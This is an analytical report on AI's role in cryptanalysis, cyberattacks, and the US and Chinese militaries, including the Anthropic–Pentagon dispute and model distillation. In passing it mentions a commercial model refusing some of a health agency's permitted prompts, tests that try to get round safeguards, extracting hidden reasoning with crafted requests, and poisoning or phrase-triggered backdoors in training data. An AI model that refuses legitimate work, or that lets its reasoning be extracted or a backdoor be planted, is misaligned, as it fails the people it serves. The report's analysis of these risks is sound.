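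The standard estimate for the best published method of factoring a large number n is

work ≈ exp(1.92 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this estimate, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes roughly a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. Weis concluded that many organisations that own data centres full of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use. The 2,048-bit keys now common in online finance are safe from this approach.

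The agents gave codebreakers better engineering. Because the software was public and the method was old, rivals can copy that engineering and mainly need chips to do it.

In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026). Both affect keys that security experts already considered too short.

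### From published attacks to withheld ones

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing what its models found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers discovered with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand the large quantum computers that, if built, are expected to break RSA. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

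The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys within hours. The AES result was harder to verify because it only made an attack faster. A machine-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

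On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported a more serious case in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and dates of discovery. They described no immediate threat to the public.

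They also said that the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

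The US government had issued a warning three days earlier, but its statements differed on how serious the threat was. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may have been written for different readers, because the NSA was urging the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the NCSC, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but also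 saw no immediate threat.

### Who gains from a secret weakness?

Anthropic and OpenAI know the methods, but it isn't their job to read other people's messages. The NSA both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications, so a report of a weakness could help it with either job. The companies have said they told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose. They have not said whether they also handed over working methods, and there is no public evidence that the NSA has used the findings to spy.

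Its advice works against any such use, because each foreign network that switches to the new standards becomes harder to read. American banks and government departments rely on much the same algorithms as foreign ones, so Washington would harm its own country by leaving everyone exposed. But a switch protects only future messages. If the weaknesses affect encryption and not just signatures, an agency that stored foreign messages years ago might now be able to read them.

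The home government of the leading firms therefore benefits even if it never attacks anyone. It hears first, has a say in when others hear, and can start repairs before the public knows they are needed. Britain, one of the United States' closest allies, depended on an American briefing. A government whose firms are a year behind hears at the same time as everyone else.

How long such an advantage lasts depends on how soon somebody else finds the same thing. Two companies made discoveries separately within a few months, although they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. Every other capable laboratory can also learn from the public warning that there is something to look for. The joint statement concedes that "American labs are not the only research labs", and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from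 making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in that argument because it defends their own testing, but a rival with an equally good model could probably find the same mathematics.

### Attackers who don't need the best model

Most attackers do not need secret mathematics. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated hacking programs, first built by security testers for their own work, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups used the most prominent of these programs. It was also reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

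None of the weaknesses the automated programs exploited was new. The programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale, so attackers can find within minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The programs are also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

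This result weakens the hope that a capability lead will keep hacking ability in a few hands. A cheap model is good enough to use against a badly defended organisation, and any government or gang can download one, including the PLA. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro's weights public on 4 November. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. Owners of closed models have more control, but it is incomplete. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

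OpenAI's lead probably still matters against a hardened network. AISI has not yet run Zero Energy on other companies' models, so the size of that lead is unknown. But AISI estimates that open models generally trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap held for this kind of hacking, an open model would match the GPT-6.2 Astra of November 2026 between March and June 2027. AISI calls the resulting danger of misuse "persistent and irreversible", because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

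### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. A software company can search its own source code before anyone else sees the product, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter that described "a limited window" for strengthening defences, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The signatories argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories sell the models that defenders would use, but evidence from that summer partly supports their argument. Software makers were issuing repairs at record rates, and nobody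 had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

By late autumn the attacks had risen too, as David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had expected in September. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon began from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, "All offensive problems are technical problems". An attacker can use an AI agent on a stranger's network without caring whether it breaks something. But a hospital can't let one rewrite the software that runs its wards without testing each repair, finding a time to install it and getting someone to approve the interruption. Chismon thought autonomous defence was not yet mature enough to rely on, so he expected attackers to gain more, at least in the short term.

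In the imaginary contest between countries A and B, when both sides had the new model, each found 60 of the 100 flaws in B's software, and A was left with 24 it could use, assuming B repaired everything it found. But if B's engineers can still repair only 40 flaws in the time available, A has 36 usable flaws (60 × 0.6), the same number as when B had no access to the model. A better way to find flaws doesn't help defenders who already lack the people to fix the ones they know about.

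Defenders may fare better in cryptography, partly by luck. Governments and companies had already begun replacing RSA and similar systems because of quantum computers, so the new standards were ready when the December warnings came. Green argued in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, provided it does not undermine all the hard problems cryptographers rely on (quoted in Willison, 2026). It is better to learn that a scheme like HAWK is weak before anyone depends on it.

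Replacing old cryptography is still slow, because organisations first have to find every server, card reader and piece of machinery that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong and have some of the best engineers and coding models in the world, have given themselves until mid-2027. Smaller organisations, such as a water company with two programmers, will probably take much longer.

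## Commercial models inside the US military

Like a water company, the Pentagon has to fit new software into old systems, though it has far more money. It began using a commercial language model for classified work in 2024, came to rely on it, and replaced it in 2026 after a dispute with the company that made it. The episode offers rare evidence of how much one firm's lead benefits a state.

### Claude on classified networks

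American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also used Claude to analyse intelligence data in the Maven Smart System. Palantir, a data-analysis company, runs this system, which grew out of Project Maven, which had trained detectors for drone video.

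Anthropic had to change its rules as well as its model. It let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Safeguards in the commercial version can interrupt a harmful request, while Claude Gov only records a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, tried the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

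The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that the best closed models are only four to seven months ahead of open ones, so a firm that applied for clearance when it took the lead could easily lose that lead before it was cleared. But the clearance belongs to the company, which can use it for later models too, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers still test each new model before approving it.

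### What Claude did in operations

The public record contains little about Claude's part in actual operations. A federal appeals court wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The best-documented case came to light when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its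 chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The court records do not show what Claude did, and it might have helped to find Maduro or merely summarised documents for the planners.

According to Fox News, the US military has also confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that people made the final decisions. Those tools may not have included Claude.

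### The argument over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for its ordinary staff. It asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, given how grave a mistake could be. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

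The Pentagon held that the government decides, within the law, how to fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions to its bans. He feared the company might alter or disable a model that troops depended on. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government or refuse to do business with it, but thought that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

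On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors to choose from. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats made sense under opposite assumptions about whether the Pentagon could do without Claude.

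Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth made the supply-chain designation formal on 3 March.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

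The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Under a broader law from 2018, it held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic can't turn Claude off, it shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a threat.

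On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse argues that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California ruling has removed one designation, but the other still stands.

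Whichever side wins, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy Claude. The California court said plainly that it may choose its own suppliers.

### Replacing Claude in about seven months

The Pentagon had already started to switch AI suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the February order, and on 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago".

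| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | 0 |
| 27 August | The six-month phase-out period ends | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90 per cent has moved | 195 |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

The US military took a little over seven months to remove Claude from its secret networks. It finished late because Claude was embedded in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the BBC's findings. The delay lasted only weeks, and as far as anyone has shown, the military went on doing the same work.

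Claude's general abilities were therefore replaceable. Whatever lead Anthropic had in February, the United States did not lose a comparable advantage when it gave up Claude, because other American firms had models that were good enough. The American position was strong because the country had several such firms. This case provides little evidence about how a country with only one would fare, or what would happen if the Pentagon had to depend on foreign models.

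The people who call the switch a success have an interest in doing so. Michael had written the memorandum against Anthropic. Shyam Sankar, who said that the change had not hampered operations, is technology chief of Palantir, a Pentagon contractor (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026). Michael did not explain what his figure of 90 per cent measured, and the Pentagon has not published tests comparing the work before and after the switch. The figure also leaves out contractors' costs. Trade associations told the California court that some members had to re-engineer the products they sold to the government.

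Michael added that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than both. They may have preferred the replacements partly because those models were newer. Michael also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. An agency that can switch between suppliers can use whichever is ahead, so it matters less to the agency which one leads.

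The government was willing to do without Claude for summarising intelligence, but it still wanted Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability no rival had yet matched. In April 2026, weeks after calling Anthropic a risk, the government was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, which had just become the first model to complete one of Britain's simulated attacks. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. OpenAI soon caught up in hacking too, so the bargaining power this gave Anthropic may not have lasted long.

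### 1.7 million users

GenAI.mil is meant for the Pentagon staff who don't use Maven, which has more than 100,000 users but which most of the staff will never use. It opened for unclassified work in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Before that, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly models built by the department's own laboratories. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 were "power users" who seemed to use AI nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026).

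That is a fast start by military standards. The Royal Navy took 14 years to spread radio through its fleet. But Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users by 2 July, and the total has barely moved since. That total also includes anyone who has ever used the platform. The number of daily users, about one in six of the workforce, is a better sign of whether people have changed how they work.

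ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August, nearly nine months after officials promised in December that they would arrive soon. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that security testing took months. The new ChatGPT Mil handles documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that staff can chat with it, upload files, organise projects and build customised assistants for routine jobs such as filling in travel forms. It is useful office software that a bank or an insurer would use in much the same way.

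One anonymous official told Vincent that the government's version was still far behind what the public could buy. The official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed the gap to the limits of GenAI.mil rather than to the models. GenAI.mil did not connect to other programs or read the official's email, and the official could not use it to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

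The department says that staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform by April. The department and this official may mean different things by "agent", or staff may not all have the same tools. Either way, a slightly better model would not save this official much of the four hours. In his interview with OpenAI, Richard Danzig described a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut, an image that fits the situation well.

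Some managers are trying to change habits. Another official has told staff to put all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. But if everyone did this, the department might run short of computing power. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, said that it did not have the capacity and should choose models of the right size for each job. For many jobs that will mean a smaller, cheaper model, so it will hardly matter for those jobs who makes the best one.

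### What a head start is worth

If rivals can match a new model within months but armed forces take years to use it well, getting the model first may give a country little advantage. To estimate how much, suppose countries A and B take equally long to adopt a new model, and the benefit rises steadily from none to full as they do, but A gets the model first.

| A's head start | Time each needs to adopt it | A's greatest advantage, as a share of the full benefit | How long that advantage lasts |
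|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 10% | 4.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 50% | 6 months |
| 2 years | 5 years | 40% | 3 years |

If country A has a six-month lead and adoption takes five years, A is never ahead by more than a tenth of the full benefit. It keeps that small advantage for years, but the advantage may never be large enough to be decisive. If both countries can adopt the model in a year, A is ahead by half of the full benefit for six months, and it could choose to act then. The total advantage over time is the same in both cases, but fast adoption concentrates it in a shorter period. A two-year lead would matter even with slow adoption.

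The table assumes that both countries adopt at the same speed, which favors A. If B started six months after A but needed only four years to adopt while A needed five, B would catch up two and a half years after A started, when each had half of the benefit, and then move ahead.

The strongest reason to expect faster adoption is that the Pentagon took about two years to work Claude into its systems but roughly seven months to replace it. A military does not have to repeat much of the slow work, such as clearing suppliers, connecting data and training staff, for each new model. Once it has done this work, it could adopt a better model within months, and a lead of six months or a year would then be worth having. The nine-month wait for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil suggests that the Pentagon cannot yet adopt new models that quickly.

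### Should the Pentagon use these models at all?

Some critics would be glad if adoption stayed slow. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial models are unsafe for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They think the debate about dangerous AI has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected these uses, which already exist and can kill civilians.

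Khlaaf and her co-authors argue that developers train commercial models on huge amounts of text containing information about real people, and that nobody has a reliable way to stop that information from helping someone track or target those people. Adversaries can use widely available models for the same purpose. The researchers also argue that a military that builds on a commercial model gives its enemies new ways to attack, for example by planting misleading material where a developer is likely to collect training data. They conclude that armed forces may have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models.

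The Pentagon can answer that it tests each model before approving it, that an installed model does not change, and that people make the final decisions. Testing should catch ordinary errors, but it is less likely to catch a flaw someone designed to stay hidden until a particular phrase appears. Human control helps only if people have the time and independent information to question the model's output, and an analyst with hundreds of possible targets to check may have neither.

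Both sides of the contract dispute accepted parts of this objection. Anthropic said its model was not fit for lethal autonomous warfare, and Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a "black box". But the government conceded in court that Claude was no worse than other models in this respect, so switching to ChatGPT and Grok did not remove the danger.

If Khlaaf and her co-authors are right, a commercial lead would help an army much less, because the army would have to train separate models on data it controlled. Bloomberg trained its own model for finance, and general models soon outperformed it. The Pentagon has also largely replaced its own models with commercial ones. It could still use commercial models for travel forms and logistics but bar them from choosing targets. They would then help with most of the office work but provide little military advantage.

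## Open models in the Chinese military

China's armed forces also use models that companies built for other customers, but they don't need the developer's agreement. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. Any contractor can download R1, install it on servers with no internet connection, link it to a military customer's documents and sell the finished system. The contractor can do this without telling DeepSeek, which could hardly enforce conditions like those Anthropic put to the Pentagon.

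Other armies can do the same. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford cites a February 2026 analysis that found Russian military developers were adapting DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for the war in Ukraine.

Most of what outsiders know about AI in the PLA comes from its purchasing notices. These show what the PLA has requested or bought, but they don't prove that anyone built a requested system or that soldiers use a purchased one.

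### What the PLA asks for

Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that doubted China's data advantage in 2020, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026, *China's Military AI Wish List*). The PLA wanted software to find ships and submarines, predict unrest from news and social media, and make and detect deepfakes. It also wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It particularly wants software that helps commanders make decisions, in the hope of compensating for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

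Most of the budgets were small, the deadlines were often three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. The PLA seems to have been paying for experiments. The label "AI-related" covers virtual reality and data storage as well as language models. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check the examples.

Many of those requests came before R1. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described newer ones that mention DeepSeek by name:

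- In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a system that could translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Another request was for a command system to control a group of unmanned vehicles.
- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range that would connect to DeepSeek and other models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
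- A fourth request was for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

An import business might want most of the first system's features. The image comparison would take extra work, because DeepSeek's main models at the time handled only text. The request for a cyber range shows that the unit wanted to try AI in hacking, but not that the model was good at it.

McFaul and Bresnick's April article on the PLA's language-model purchases gives examples but no totals. It shows the range of work the PLA wants to try these models on, but not how often the PLA buys them. McFaul and Bresnick said a fuller study of the purchases would follow.

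### Who wins the contracts

Contracts are stronger evidence. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. The companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

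The PLA has found many new suppliers, but the old ones still won the most contracts individually. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence industry. Some of the apparently private companies almost certainly have ties to the state too.

The 2,090 contracts with a published price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. This total is less than the $708 million of data labelling that a single American agency put out to bid. The Chinese total excludes secret contracts, so it doesn't cover all of the PLA's spending on AI.

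*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, identified dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that builds its machines mainly around Huawei's chips. Its defence contracts are all for AI hardware, so some of the PLA's spending on "DeepSeek" pays for computers that could run any open model.

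### What is actually in use

Public evidence of use is much more limited. Cheung and Lau report that some trials were under way, and that a leading designer of Chinese fighter aircraft said his team was using DeepSeek. Police forces were also trying it, but mostly to draft documents.

Military researchers in China disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Some praise them because they run on Chinese chips. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy consider R1 far too large for small drones. Evaluations found that DeepSeek's models sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes complained that the tests were too small to be reliable.

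In 2023, DataExa, a company in Xiamen, launched Tianji, a language model made for the military. According to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, Tianji answers military questions, plans missions, allocates forces, improves operations such as transport, and compiles intelligence. Customers can choose a version with 7, 14, 72 or at least 130 billion parameters and run DeepSeek alongside it. The three smaller sizes match the Qwen models that Alibaba released openly in 2023, so DataExa may have started from them, though the match could be a coincidence.

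The 130-billion-parameter version appears to need six Huawei Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so a headquarters could run it on one server. Six chips is a plausible number, because the model takes up 260 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter and the chips hold 384 gigabytes in total.

One of DataExa's sample questions is which radars the aircraft carrier USS George Washington has. Answering it depends more on good reference data than on a capable model. The more ambitious claims are that a regional command uses Tianji to organise ammunition transport, and that a joint operations centre used it to shorten the sequence from threat assessment through damage assessment to eight seconds. A missile would usually take longer than that to reach its target, so the figure probably describes computing time or a simulation.

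These claims seem to come mainly from DataExa's own publicity. A procurement document confirms that DataExa supplied a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly the National University of Defense Technology, but it doesn't show that a command uses Tianji in its operations.

### Learning from a rival's answers

The PLA uses Chinese models because their weights are open, and those models gain some of the ability of closed American models through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former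 Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, explains four ways to use the stronger model, or teacher:

- It can write new problems and solutions for the weaker model, or student, to learn from.
- It can reveal the steps of its reasoning, which the student learns to imitate. American developers often hide these steps, but carefully worded requests can sometimes extract them.
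- It can remove errors and duplicates from the student's other training data.
- It can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. This is most valuable when the work is hard to check, such as moving a large program into another programming language without losing any features.

Training a model to copy a larger model's answers does not give it all of the larger model's abilities. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the Qwen model that imitated a larger model's solutions got better at mathematics but much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved both, so using the larger model to grade answers may work better than copying its answers.

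Military researchers also use distillation. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a PLA unit that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code, and reported almost no loss of quality. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications and found several institutions with military links using the outputs of American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Most of this is research, so it again shows the PLA's interests more than its capabilities.

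Developers can also combine open weights with distillation. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under American export controls, for research using DeepSeek-70B and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Meta's open-weight Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1 model. If so, the laboratory wanted to run an American model that a Chinese company had improved.

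### What American laboratories allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of trying to distil Claude. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that, by Anthropic's count, they had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. She called this a breach of contract, because Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models this way. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

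The numbers have since grown. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from another Washington think tank, gives Anthropic's figures for each company:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and they cover different periods. If they are roughly right, DeepSeek, the company the PLA repeatedly names in its requests, accounts for only about 0.3 per cent of the total.

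This weakens one of CNAS's arguments. CNAS cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It points out that even a third of that would be far more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek had only 150,000 of the exchanges, which contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing, but these figures don't show that it did.

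In September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of such campaigns and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. They could have contributed to later updates but not to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

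### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Cheung, who does not defend the practice, calls its role important but "not decisive".

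Test scores can't settle how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Chinese models are closest to American ones in fields such as coding, which may be easiest to distil. But customers also pay for coding, so Chinese developers would probably have concentrated on it anyway. CNAS notes that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

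Chinese developers have also done good work of their own. In testimony to a House committee, Chan pointed to their progress in quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Moonshot designed one version of Kimi to run at only four bits per parameter. Quantization would help a contractor put a model on a small military server, regardless of where the model's skills came from.

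The most prominent reply to the accusations has come from China's Commerce Ministry. It called them groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its reply does not address the fake accounts, which are the main difference between what Anthropic alleges and ordinary practice.

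### The autumn crackdown

American developers have made their models harder to copy. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, since such edits can expose a model's reasoning. The three agencies also advised companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that a model trained on them learns less. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

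The crackdown already seems to have had some effect. Z.AI, one of the six accused companies, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing.

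These reports rest on anonymous sources, and a company that has fallen behind may want to blame the US government. Z.AI also managed to release a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design made it as good as models three or four times as large.

Chinese developers will keep what they have already learned despite the crackdown. Once one of them publishes a strong open model, the others can distil that model instead, and the PLA's contractors can keep using every model they have downloaded.

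### How many months behind?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models range from about two months to nine. Just Security puts the average since 2023 at about seven months. Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026) that the crackdown could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

SCSP reports the gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 by the middle of 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month, so dividing the gap by 1.2 gives its approximate length in months.

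| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, SCSP | January 2025 | 3 points, or 2–3 months |
| Chinese and American models, SCSP | November 2025 | 9 points, or 7–8 months |
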